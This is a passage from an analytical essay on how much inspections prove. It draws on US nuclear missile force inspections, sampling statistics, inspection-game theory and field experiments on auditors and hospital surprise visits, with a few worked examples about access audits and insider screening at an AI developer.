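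For Malmstrom, the reviewer would need to know how long the guards took to retake the silo, the time limit, and an estimate of how long attackers would need to reach the warhead. A few seconds might matter very little. Kowalski said that a failure didn't mean the wing couldn't accomplish its mission, but that claim is less convincing here than at Minot, because the exercise tested the security of a weapon directly. The internal reviewers wrote that this failure "detracts from the Wing's ability to conduct its day-to-day mission".

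### The decision to withhold the grades

The 2017 decision to classify inspection grades has left outsiders with even less to check these claims against. According to Pons, in *Nuclear Inspection grade restricted in evaluation, decoration and award comments*, the overall and main-area grades of any surety inspection with a report dated 15 March 2017 or later are classified as at least confidential. The same change took effect for readiness inspection grades on 1 June.

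The policy of concealing nuclear inspection results also covers the Navy, according to CBS News' *AP: U.S. nuclear inspection results now concealed*. It grew out of the Pentagon's secret 2014 internal review, which recommended that the Air Force adopt the Navy's practice. The public learned of the change only from a notice that an Air Force personnel office posted for staff that June. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the chiefs were "comfortable with the secrecy".

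Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists objected that the policy treats incompetence as a valid secret. Chuck Hagel, who had ordered the 2014 reviews as defence secretary, did not comment on the decision but warned that withholding information invites distrust. The Associated Press pointed out that its reporting on the missile force in 2013 and 2014 had started from published grades.

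The official argument that grades could help adversaries supports delaying their release, but not keeping them secret permanently. Adversaries could learn from a failing grade which base is weak, but this helps them only until the base fixes its problems. Malmstrom passed its retest about ten weeks after it failed in August, so the Air Force could have withheld the failing grade until then and still told the public that year.

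Inspectors returned to Minot in the first week of February 2025. Ogden (2025), in *Minot AFB airmen complete Nuclear Surety Inspection*, reported that the missile wing and the bomber wing had both "completed" the inspection, but gave no grade for either. A unit can complete an inspection and still fail it. Colonel Jesse Lamarand, who commanded the bomber wing, told a local business group that the force was safe, secure and reliable, and spoke of the trust this builds in the American people.

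## How much a passed inspection proves

Even if the Air Force had announced in 2025 that Minot's missile wing had passed its inspection, an outsider could not have interpreted the result without knowing how often unreliable wings pass the same inspection. A pass is evidence of reliability only to the extent that reliable units pass more often than unreliable ones. Organisations can easily publish a pass rate, but few know how many unreliable units passed.

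### Whether an unreliable unit would also pass

Let *r* be the chance that a reliable unit passes, and *u* the chance that an unreliable unit passes. After a unit passes, the odds that it is reliable equal the odds before the inspection multiplied by *r*/*u*, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio of a pass.

Suppose that 97 percent of reliable units pass, and so do 95 percent of unreliable ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a unit is reliable by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02. If an outsider initially gave the unit an 80 percent chance of being reliable, or odds of 4 to 1, the pass raises the odds to 4.08 to 1, a chance of 80.3 percent. The outsider learns almost nothing, although an official could truthfully announce that about 97 percent of all units had passed.

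The next table starts from the same 80 percent and keeps *r* at 97 percent, but varies how many unreliable units pass.

| Unreliable units that pass (*u*) | Chance that a unit is reliable if it passes | Chance that it is reliable if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 80.3 percent | 70.6 percent |
| 40 percent | 90.7 percent | 16.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 97.5 percent | 11.8 percent |

Repeating a weak inspection adds little. Ten passes in a row at the weakest inspection in the table would raise the chance that a unit is reliable from 80 to 83 percent. A unit would need 43 such passes to match one pass at an inspection that lets through 40 percent of unreliable units. Even these figures overstate the value of repetition, because they treat each visit as independent evidence, and a unit that has learned to satisfy one team will probably satisfy it again.

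The probability that an unreliable unit passes, *u*, is hard to estimate because it requires another way of finding out which units are unreliable. The nearest thing to an estimate for the nuclear force comes from the months after the 2007 warhead incident, when the Air Force's inspectors passed four of the five units that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency considered unsatisfactory. If the agency was right about all five, *u* was about 80 percent, though a sample of five is compatible with anything from 28 to 99 percent. If every reliable unit had passed, the likelihood ratio would have been 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a pass would have raised an 80 percent chance that a unit was reliable to 83 percent.

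People also tend to read a pass rate as the chance that someone who passed is competent. In 2014, 97 percent of officers passed the missile force's retest, but we can't tell how likely those officers were to be competent without knowing how many officers with poor knowledge would have passed too.

### Thirty checks without a failure

Inspectors often check *n* people or records and find nothing wrong. Let *p* be the true failure rate, the share of all such people or records that would fail. If inspectors choose at random and the results are independent, each check passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

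The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which all *n* checks would come back clean 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. For 30 checks, 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> is 0.905, so the bound is 9.5 percent. If nearly one officer in ten would fail, 30 officers picked at random would still all pass about one time in 20.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials, where doctors may be tempted to call a treatment harmless because none of a few patients had a bad reaction. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, recommends the statistician Hanley's shortcut of dividing three by the number of cases.

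| Checks, all passed | Exact upper bound on the failure rate | Hanley's shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 percent | 30 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 | 3.0 percent | 3 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 1 percent |

To claim a failure rate below 1 percent, an organisation needs 299 clean checks. Inspectors tested only 11 crews in the simulator at Minot in 2013.

The bound is also too low if inspectors overlook faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a trial that reports none. If a check has probability *d* of revealing a fault that is present, the bound becomes (1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>)/*d*. If inspectors notice only half the faults, 30 clean checks are compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 percent.

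The upper bound isn't a best estimate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that planners who use it as one to be cautious may make worse decisions. They prefer to include existing knowledge in the estimate. A simple way to do this is to treat earlier experience as extra checks. If similar units had 2 failures in 20 checks, and that experience seems fully relevant, 30 new clean checks bring the estimate to 2/50, or 4 percent. If similar units had 1 failure in 100 checks, the same 30 clean checks bring it to 1/130, or 0.8 percent. This method is sensible, but an organisation has an interest in choosing flattering comparisons, so it should also publish the upper bound.

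This arithmetic doesn't apply to a hand-picked sample. If a commander had chosen the best 30 of Malmstrom's roughly 190 launch officers for inspection, all 30 could have passed even if the other 160, or 84 percent of the total, would have failed.

If 30 officers copy from the same answer key, their results are not independent. The examiner has in effect tested one person, and with *n* = 1, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95 percent.

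Preparation causes a different problem, because it changes what the inspectors measure. If a unit has practiced for weeks, as Malmstrom did before its clean retest, the bound applies only to its failure rate when prepared. More checks on the same day would not show how often it fails when unprepared.

A very large sample can't make up for dishonest answers. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99 percent of residents have answered, burglaries are probably rare, and if only 10 percent have answered, they may not be. Both conclusions depend on residents telling the truth. Similarly, crews at the Air Force's other two missile bases said nothing about leaked tests, but their silence is evidence against leaks there only if they would have reported them.

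### Finding faulty access grants

The previous formula suits a large or continuing stream of work, such as shifts or test sessions. An auditor with a finite list can calculate the chance of finding a fault directly. Suppose that an AI developer has 500 access grants, each a record that lets a person or program use some part of its systems, and that 10 are faulty. A grant might be faulty because it belongs to a contractor who has left.

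Let *N* be the number of grants, *K* the number of faulty ones and *n* the number that the auditor checks at random, without checking any twice. The chance of missing all the faulty grants is the number of samples that contain only sound grants, divided by the number of all possible samples:

C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In this example, the formula simplifies to 450/500 × 449/499 × … × 441/491, with one fraction for each of the ten faulty grants. The result is 0.345, so an auditor who checks 50 grants has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one faulty one. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the auditor would need to check 129 grants, about a quarter of the list.

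A 10 percent sample would miss every faulty grant about one time in three. If only one of the 500 grants is faulty, the auditor's chance of finding it equals the share of grants checked, so 50 checks give a 10 percent chance and a 95 percent chance requires 475. A thief needs only one way in, so where a single bad grant could expose a model's weights, the auditor should check every grant of that kind rather than a sample.

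These figures also depend on the auditor recognising every faulty grant they check. An auditor who recognises only half of them would have about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one in 129 checks, rather than 95 percent.

The list itself may be incomplete. If an administrator has created a secret account and left it off the list of 500, the auditor can't find it by sampling from that list, however many grants they check. The auditor therefore has to build a separate list from the systems that enforce access and compare it with the one the administrators provided.

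### Rare insiders and false alarms

Employees who intend serious harm are uncommon, unlike faulty access grants, which may be fairly common. Suppose that an AI developer screens 2,000 employees, four of whom plan to misuse their access. The base rate *b* (the share of such insiders among all staff) is then 0.2 percent. Suppose also that the screening has a sensitivity *s* (the share of insiders it flags) of 80 percent and a false alarm rate *f* (the share of innocent people it flags) of 5 percent.

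On average, the screening flags 3.2 of the four insiders and 99.8 of the 1,996 others. Insiders therefore make up about 3 percent of the 103 people flagged. In general, their share is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *s* is the fraction of insiders who are flagged, *b* is the fraction of people screened who are insiders, and *f* is the false alarm rate. For half of those flagged to be insiders, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.16 percent.

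The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by an American advisory body, works out what would happen if agencies gave polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. The council assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence supported. Examiners can set a "suspicious" threshold for failing to catch most spies, or a "friendly" one to spare innocent people.

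| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of spies among those who fail | 0.5 percent | 4.9 percent |

At the suspicious threshold, 200 innocent people fail the polygraph for each spy who does, compared with 31 in the AI developer example. The ratio is higher because spies are half as common in the council's example and the false alarm rate is 16 percent rather than 5. At the friendly threshold, spies make up almost ten times as large a share of those who fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

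Passing a polygraph test at a "friendly" threshold, one set so that few innocent people fail, is weak evidence that someone is not a spy. If 1 in 1,000 employees is a spy, so is about 1 in 1,245 of those who pass. Yet the National Research Council found that officials widely believed anyone who passed was "cleared". It also suspected that several agencies used friendly thresholds. In one set of 8,784 Pentagon examinations, only 290 people, or 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. The council thought even three such tests during the FBI agent Robert Hanssen's 15 years of spying would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

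The polygraph is probably less accurate in actual screening than in the table. The council relied on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, in which examiners could ask about a specific event. Examiners who screen employees have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret. A trained spy may also know how to alter the readings.

The polygraph may still frighten some people into confessing or deter some would-be spies. The council thought this likely, although it found little research on deterrence. But this benefit depends on people believing the machine works, so it is no reason to trust a passed test.

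The same test is far more useful when investigators already have grounds for suspicion. The council considered a somewhat less accurate polygraph that catches half of all liars. If half the people tested are guilty, 81 percent of those who fail are guilty. If one in 1,000 is guilty, the figure drops to 0.4 percent. A flag from routine screening should therefore lead to an investigation, and should not be enough on its own to end someone's career.

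If the AI developer put its 103 flagged employees through a second check, just as accurate but with mistakes unrelated to the first's, the second check would flag about 2.6 insiders and five innocent people. A third of those flagged twice would then be insiders. But the two checks together would miss an average of 1.4 of the four insiders, compared with 0.8 for the first check alone. The council saw good theoretical reasons for combining checks this way but found no serious research on doing it in security screening.

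### Why the timing matters

The calculations so far apply to faults that remain until somebody finds them. But an operator who breaks a rule deliberately can choose when to do it, and may know when the inspectors are coming. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys mathematical models of this contest between operator and inspector, which researchers first developed for arms control in the 1960s and later applied to auditing and pollution.

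The simplest model covers one month, in which an inspection happens with probability *q* and always catches a violation. An operator who breaks a rule gains *g* if there is no inspection and loses *c* if there is one. Obeying the rule brings neither gain nor loss. Breaking it therefore brings an average gain of (1 − *q*)*g* − *qc*, which is zero or less if *q* is at least *g*/(*g* + *c*).

Avenhaus uses ticket checks on public transport as an example because they are simple enough to calculate how much inspection is needed. If a passenger saves €3 by not buying a ticket and ends up €57 worse off if caught, inspectors need to check 3/60, or 5 percent, of journeys. If the loss is only four times the gain, the required rate rises to 20 percent, and if the two are equal, to 50 percent. Inspectors should therefore check most often where the gain from a violation is large relative to the penalty,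 as may well be the case for an employee who could sell a model's weights for a fortune.

A predictable inspection schedule loses most of its deterrent effect. The Air Force used to inspect its wings every 18 months. Suppose that units know the exact month and can remove all traces of a violation within a few weeks. A violation then has no chance of being caught in the first 17 months and is certain to be caught in the 18th, so anyone who calculates this way will avoid violations only in the last month. Violations that leave lasting traces, such as a missing component, are harder to hide, so the schedule deters them for longer.

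If inspectors instead decide at random each month whether to visit, with a 1 in 18 chance, they make the same number of visits on average. Every month then carries some risk of an inspection, but the risk is so small that it deters only people whose loss if caught would be at least 17 times their possible gain. Inspectors may still need to come more often or impose heavier penalties.

Surprise visits also lose some of their effect if their number is fixed, because operators who count them can tell when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover and an operator who sees each visit. If the inspector has one visit for *T* months, the best plan is to give each month except the last an overall 1/(*T* + *c*/*g*) chance of a visit, and the last month the remaining probability.

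When the period is two months and the penalty equals the gain *g*, the inspector visits in the first month with a chance of one-third and otherwise in the second. An operator who breaks the rule at once succeeds two-thirds of the time and is caught one-third of the time, for an average gain of *g*/3. An operator who waits can safely break the rule in the second month if the inspector has already been, which also gives an average of *g*/3. The visit has to be more likely in the second month because an early visit leaves that month unguarded.

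If the inspector makes one visit a year and the penalty is four times the gain from breaking the rule, the inspector should come with a chance of 1 in 16 in each of the first 11 months and 5 in 16 in December. The operator can still expect to gain 11/16 of *g* by waiting for the visit and breaking the rule afterwards. A separate random draw each month, with a 20 percent chance of a visit, removes this advantage but requires an average of 2.4 visits a year. A visit in March then doesn't make it any safer to break the rule in April, just as reactor workers who return to the drug-testing pool straight after a test can be picked again.

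Inspectors can disclose how often they come. Von Stengel shows that if an inspector can publicly commit to the random schedule, the operator will obey the rules for as long as any visits remain. The inspector announces the chances of a visit but not the dates, and needs a random device that others can check, so that nobody can quietly move a visit to a more convenient week.

### Where the inspection game goes wrong

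The calculation understates the required inspection rate if inspectors miss violations. If an inspection has a probability *d* of catching a violation, the required rate rises to *g*/(*d*(*g* + *c*)). With a penalty four times the gain and inspectors who catch half of all violations, the rate doubles from 20 to 40 percent. With a penalty equal to the gain and inspectors who catch 40 percent, the rate is 125 percent, so even a visit every month would not be enough.

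False alarms weaken deterrence too, because people who may be punished even if they obey have less to gain from obeying. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) questions the usual assumption that whatever hurts the operator helps the inspector, since both want to avoid false alarms.

Many failures don't involve weighing a gain against a penalty, such as when a launch officer misreads a code in the twentieth hour of a shift. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from quality control and accident prevention, where inspectors face no opponent. The sampling formulas may help to find mistakes like the launch officer's, but a surprise visit won't deter them. Penalties also won't deter someone who expects to die, as the Germanwings co-pilot did.

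People who do calculate respond less sharply than the formula suggests. In a laboratory experiment, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines, depending on whether inspectors had found them complying. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, so a real organisation should not expect violations to vanish at exactly 20 percent. Field experiments on notice and random selection are a better guide to how much violations would fall.

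In von Stengel's model, the inspector would most like everyone to obey, but prefers a detected violation to an undetected one. Of the model's assumptions, this is the most likely to fail in an organisation that inspects itself. When inspectors work for the command that owns the unit, as the Air Force's did, a failed inspection embarrasses their superiors immediately, while an undetected fault may never cause trouble. If inspectors lose more by reporting a violation than by missing it, they have a reason not to look very hard, and sending them more often or at random will not change that.

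## Experiments on how inspectors are paid, chosen and announced

Four economists tested whether a regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat could get more honest reports from factory pollution auditors by changing who chose and paid them. The other studies of inspection design come from hospitals, town halls, workplaces and restaurant kitchens, so the results need some adapting before they apply to a missile crew.

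### Auditors who worked for the polluter

A 1996 court order requires many of Gujarat's dirtier factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off anyone who filed a false report, and barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three consecutive years.

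Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Because the fees were so low, many auditors were presumably writing down readings they had never taken.

The researchers ran a two-year trial with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

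Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then did back-checks, independently repeating a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days after the visit. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

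Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system without warning the factories' auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups. The figures below are derived from the researchers' regression estimates for eight pollutants.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44.3 percent | 38.5 percent |
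| Readings over the legal limit, according to auditors | 15.5 percent | 33.1 percent |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, they passed about 65 percent of true violations as clean under the old system and 14 percent under the reformed one. If they sometimes did, both shares were higher. These shares correspond to *u*, the chance that an unreliable unit passes. A clean reading from an auditor was therefore weak evidence under the old system and fairly good evidence under the reformed one.

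The false readings also clustered just under the limit, where they satisfied the rule without looking too good. For dust in chimney smoke, auditors under the old system reported 73 percent of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. Auditors under the reformed system still reported 39 percent there, against 14 percent in the back-checks, so the reform reduced the invention of readings but did not end it.

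In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system, where somebody else chose, paid and checked it. This is perhaps the most useful result in the trial, because it rules out the explanation that the reform attracted more honest auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

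About six months after the last audits, the researchers had the factories' pollution measured again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, and nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. For scale, the legal limit on one standard measure of organic waste in water was 30 milligrams per litre, and the standard deviation of that measure was about 200 milligrams per litre at factories that discharged without further treatment.

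The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which cut their pollution but often stayed over the limit. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the factory expected the regulator to act on them.

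The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old-system group. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers argued against the cap because those factories had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The trial has other limits. Around 30 percent of factories filed no audit in a given year, though the share was similar in both groups. Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could pollute less than usual on the day of the visit. The researchers also warned that the colleges might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. They estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive".

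### Which of the four changes did the work

Every factory in the reformed group got all of the changes, so the comparison between groups measures their combined effect. To measure each change separately, the researchers would have had to give different factories different combinations, and 473 factories were too few for that.

They also doubted that the parts would work alone. If the factory still chose its auditor, back-checks would do little, because an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Random assignment would help little if the fee did not cover the measurements. These arguments are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

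The evidence on accuracy pay is indirect. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, the pollution auditors reported in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports in the other group hardly changed. But auditors also learned around then how the formula scored their first-year readings, so some may have improved because they saw how inaccurate those readings had been or realised how closely somebody was comparing the figures.

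The evidence on back-checks is weaker still, and the researchers called it tentative. After the colleges made surprise back-checks at old-system factories, the audit firms involved reported more accurately at other factories under that system.

Until 2011, Italian mayors could choose the auditors of their own towns' accounts. A reform then replaced this with random assignment, starting in each town when the current auditor's term ended, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. Because these terms ended at different times, *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not. Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran better surpluses and repaid more debt, mostly because they increased their capacity to raise taxes.

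The effect was largest where auditors had been most at risk of serving the mayor, as we would expect if independence caused it. It was also larger where auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests a possible trade-off, since a stranger has less reason to please the mayor but may know less about the town. Her results support random assignment even without the back-checks and accuracy pay used in Gujarat. However, they concern budgets rather than the truth of audit reports, and a healthier budget is only indirect evidence that an auditor was honest.

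India has since adopted part of the Gujarat design nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors to projects. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still lists audits that an auditor undertakes "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the owner). The rules also make an agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance, but the clause assigning this duty does not mention repeat measurements. If the guidelines let owners pay auditors directly and nobody repeats the measurements, the Gujarat trial gives little reason to expect the same results.

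### Surprise visits to hospitals

Since 2006, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has inspected them without warning, in visits that last about a week. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (2017), Barnett, Olenski and Jena compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and about 1.7 million admissions under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people.

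Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22. That is about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks, with an interval of about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals the death rate fell further, from 6.41 to 5.93 percent.

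The researchers could not say what staff did differently. Infections with a common hospital bacterium, deaths after cardiac arrest and two measures of patient safety did not change significantly. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggests that staff may concentrate better and make better decisions when observed. That explanation fits the result, but nobody measured concentration.

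The death rate went back up once the inspectors had gone. A surprise visit denies a hospital weeks of preparation, but its staff still know they are being inspected once the inspectors arrive. If the effect is real, inspectors see slightly better care than patients normally get, even on surprise visits. Missile crews probably respond the same way when an evaluator arrives at the capsule, so a no-notice inspection may still overestimate how they perform on an ordinary shift.

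The best test of whether surprise helps inspectors find more problems, a trial in Danish hospitals, found no benefit. Critics in Denmark had complained that announced visits showed inspectors an "arranged reality", according to the trial's protocol, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (2015). Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to surprise visits and 11 to announced ones, and reported the results in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017). The two groups did equally well on the performance indicators, according to the summary by PSNet (2017), an American government website on patient safety.

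With 23 hospitals, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. The hospitals had also agreed to take part, so they knew that a surprise visit was possible. The trial compared what inspectors found during visits, which gives little evidence of how staff behaved during the rest of the year. An Australian research protocol, *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, points out that the Danish researchers did not examine whether surprise visits changed a hospital's safety culture. Australia made short-notice visits compulsory for all its hospitals after its own trial in 2017.

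Surprise should matter most for faults that people can hide or fix during the notice period. The guards at Malmstrom, for example, would probably have done worse in their retest without the weeks of practice. A hospital that lacks equipment or a written procedure, however, may still lack it after a month's notice. The case for unannounced inspection is still reasonable, but it rests more on this kind of argument than on experiments.

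### Randomly chosen workplaces in California

It is hard to tell whether inspections make workplaces safer. If inspectors tend to go where somebody has recently been hurt, the workplaces they visit will look more dangerous than others, regardless of whether the inspections work. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that results can still be highly inaccurate after the usual statistical adjustments.

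California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which largely avoids this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to a House committee, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs, wages or sales.

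The fall in costs makes it less likely that firms simply recorded fewer of their injuries after an inspection. A firm that stopped recording cuts and bruises would report fewer injuries but save little on compensation.

The study compared inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show how much notice inspectors should give or who should pay them. Its main lesson for inspection design is that an agency can measure what its visits achieved if it picked some of them at random. The Air Force has only three missile wings, too few to compare in this way, but it has several hundred launch officers. It could pick some crews at random for extra evaluations and later give every crew the same unfamiliar simulator test.

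### Tired inspectors and the last place they visited

Independent inspectors can still be inconsistent. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that an inspector who had just visited a bad establishment cited more violations at the next one.

Inspectors also became more lenient during the day, citing 3.2 percent fewer violations with each further inspection, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, an inspector would cite about 12 percent fewer violations on the fifth visit of the day than on the first. Inspectors also cited 5.1 percent fewer on visits likely to run past the end of a shift. The researchers analysed ordinary inspections rather than running an experiment, so the results depend on how well they allowed for differences between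 the places visited.

These effects are small next to the false reporting in Gujarat, but they could still decide a close case, such as a wing one deficiency away from failing. A chief inspector can reduce them with little effort by scheduling the most important checks for the morning, limiting the number of checks per day, and varying the order in which teams visit units, so that the same wing doesn't always follow the weakest one.

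Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on rotation, another common remedy for inspectors who grow too close to the people they inspect. The old system already made factories change audit firms after three years, but the factory also chose the next firm, so an auditor who wanted work had the same reason to be lenient.

### What carries over to checks on people

The lesson about choosing and paying inspectors carries over most easily, because an organisation can apply it without measuring anything about the operators. Commanders who certify their own crews, and inspectors who work for the command that owns the wing, have a conflict of interest much like that of the Gujarat auditors. An outsider would be less biased than an officer's commander but would know the officer less well, which the Italian evidence suggests is a drawback. A sensible compromise would be to let commanders keep certifying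 people and have an official from elsewhere review a random sample of their approvals.

Back-checks should work well for tests of competence. A second examiner could retest a random fifth of the crews within two weeks, using a new simulator scenario of similar difficulty. Crews might do slightly better the second time because they have had practice, so a consistent drop in scores would be a strong sign that the first examiner had been lenient or that somebody had leaked the first test.

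The results of back-checks also have to have consequences. When the Defense Threat Reduction Agency inspected units alongside the Air Force, its inspections were in effect back-checks, but the Air Force's ratings stood even where the two disagreed. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors lost money if their readings kept differing from the back-checks.

Fitness for duty is harder to recheck because it changes so quickly. A laboratory can retest part of the same urine sample, but nobody can measure afterwards how tired an officer was during a shift. A back-check ten days later, which worked for factories, would reveal almost nothing about the officer's fitness on that shift.

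A back-check can test the work of the people who vet officers, by taking a sample of files and confirming that the vetters called the referees and requested the records. Such a check could have exposed the failure to follow up on the medical history of Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher. But loyalty itself can't be measured, even with a second interview. If both interviewers find an officer trustworthy, the officer may be trustworthy or may have told them the same lie.

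Paying vetters for accurate judgements of trustworthiness would be a mistake, because the true answer almost never comes to light. The organisation would have to reward them for agreeing with a colleague or for the number of people they flagged. Rewarding agreement would encourage vetters to guess what the colleague would say, and rewarding flags would encourage them to accuse innocent people, who vastly outnumber the insider threats.

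## Reports, surveys and investigations that find what inspections miss

Several of the failures described so far came to light without an inspector. A drug inquiry exposed the cheating at Malmstrom, a worried sailor reported the cheating at Charleston, and a leaked email revealed what commanders at Minot thought of their crews. Inspectors see a unit for only a week or so, but someone who works there all year usually knows about a problem. Whether that person reports it depends on the personal risk, who receives the report and what happens afterward.

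### A confidential study of the missile force

In November 2012, the general in charge of the missile force told the Air Force chief of staff that its members got into trouble more often than the rest of the service. The chief of staff gave the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, 90 days to investigate. *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014) describes focus groups at all three missile bases with 112 service members and 15 spouses, who also filled in a short questionnaire.

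One set of questions measured burnout, the feeling of being exhausted, cynical and ineffective at work. Participants rated how often they felt tired, hopeless or trapped, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and the researchers treated an average of 4 or more as burnout. The 13 launch officers averaged 4.4, and so did 20 junior security guards, according to CBS News' *Troubles with U.S. nuke program run deep*. The chefs, who cook alone at the missile sites, also scored above the cut-off.

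The thirteen officers had all volunteered to take part and made up about 3 percent of the force's launch officers. Assuming their scores had a standard deviation of 1, an average of 4.4 is compatible with a true average anywhere from 3.8 to 5.0. Officers with complaints may have been more eager to take part, or the most exhausted may have stayed away. RAND held no focus groups at other kinds of bases, so we can't tell from the scores whether launch officers were worse off than, say, aircraft mechanics. Hardison said the findings needed confirmation from a larger sample.

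The comments were more useful than the scores. In most jobs, people complained mainly about staff shortages and about leaders who micromanaged them and expected perfection. CBS News quoted one participant as saying that people no longer cared whether things went properly and only wanted to stay out of trouble. Senior officers heard about this fear of failure when RAND gave them its results in February 2013, almost a year before they announced the cheating at Malmstrom.

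RAND's main findings did not include the cheating, although officers were texting each other answers during the period when the focus groups met. Confidentiality let officers complain about a boss at little risk, but admitting to cheating would have meant confessing in front of colleagues and probably implicating some of them.

### What the court-martial figures meant

RAND also found that courts-martial per head in the missile force were 129 percent above the Air Force average in 2011 and 145 percent above it in 2012. Lesser punishments were 29 and 23 percent above average in those years.

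Hardison and colleagues warned against reading these figures as a direct measure of bad behaviour. One large drug case at a missile base accounted for part of the rise in courts-martial. At a base with about 3,250 people, such as Malmstrom, just ten extra courts-martial raise the yearly rate by 3 per 1,000. The missile force may also have had more people in high-risk groups, or commanders who punished things that others let pass. But many people in the force had passed the Personnel Reliability Program's screening. The researchers argued that people who had been screened should have got into trouble less often than other airmen, so even an average rate would have been a concern.

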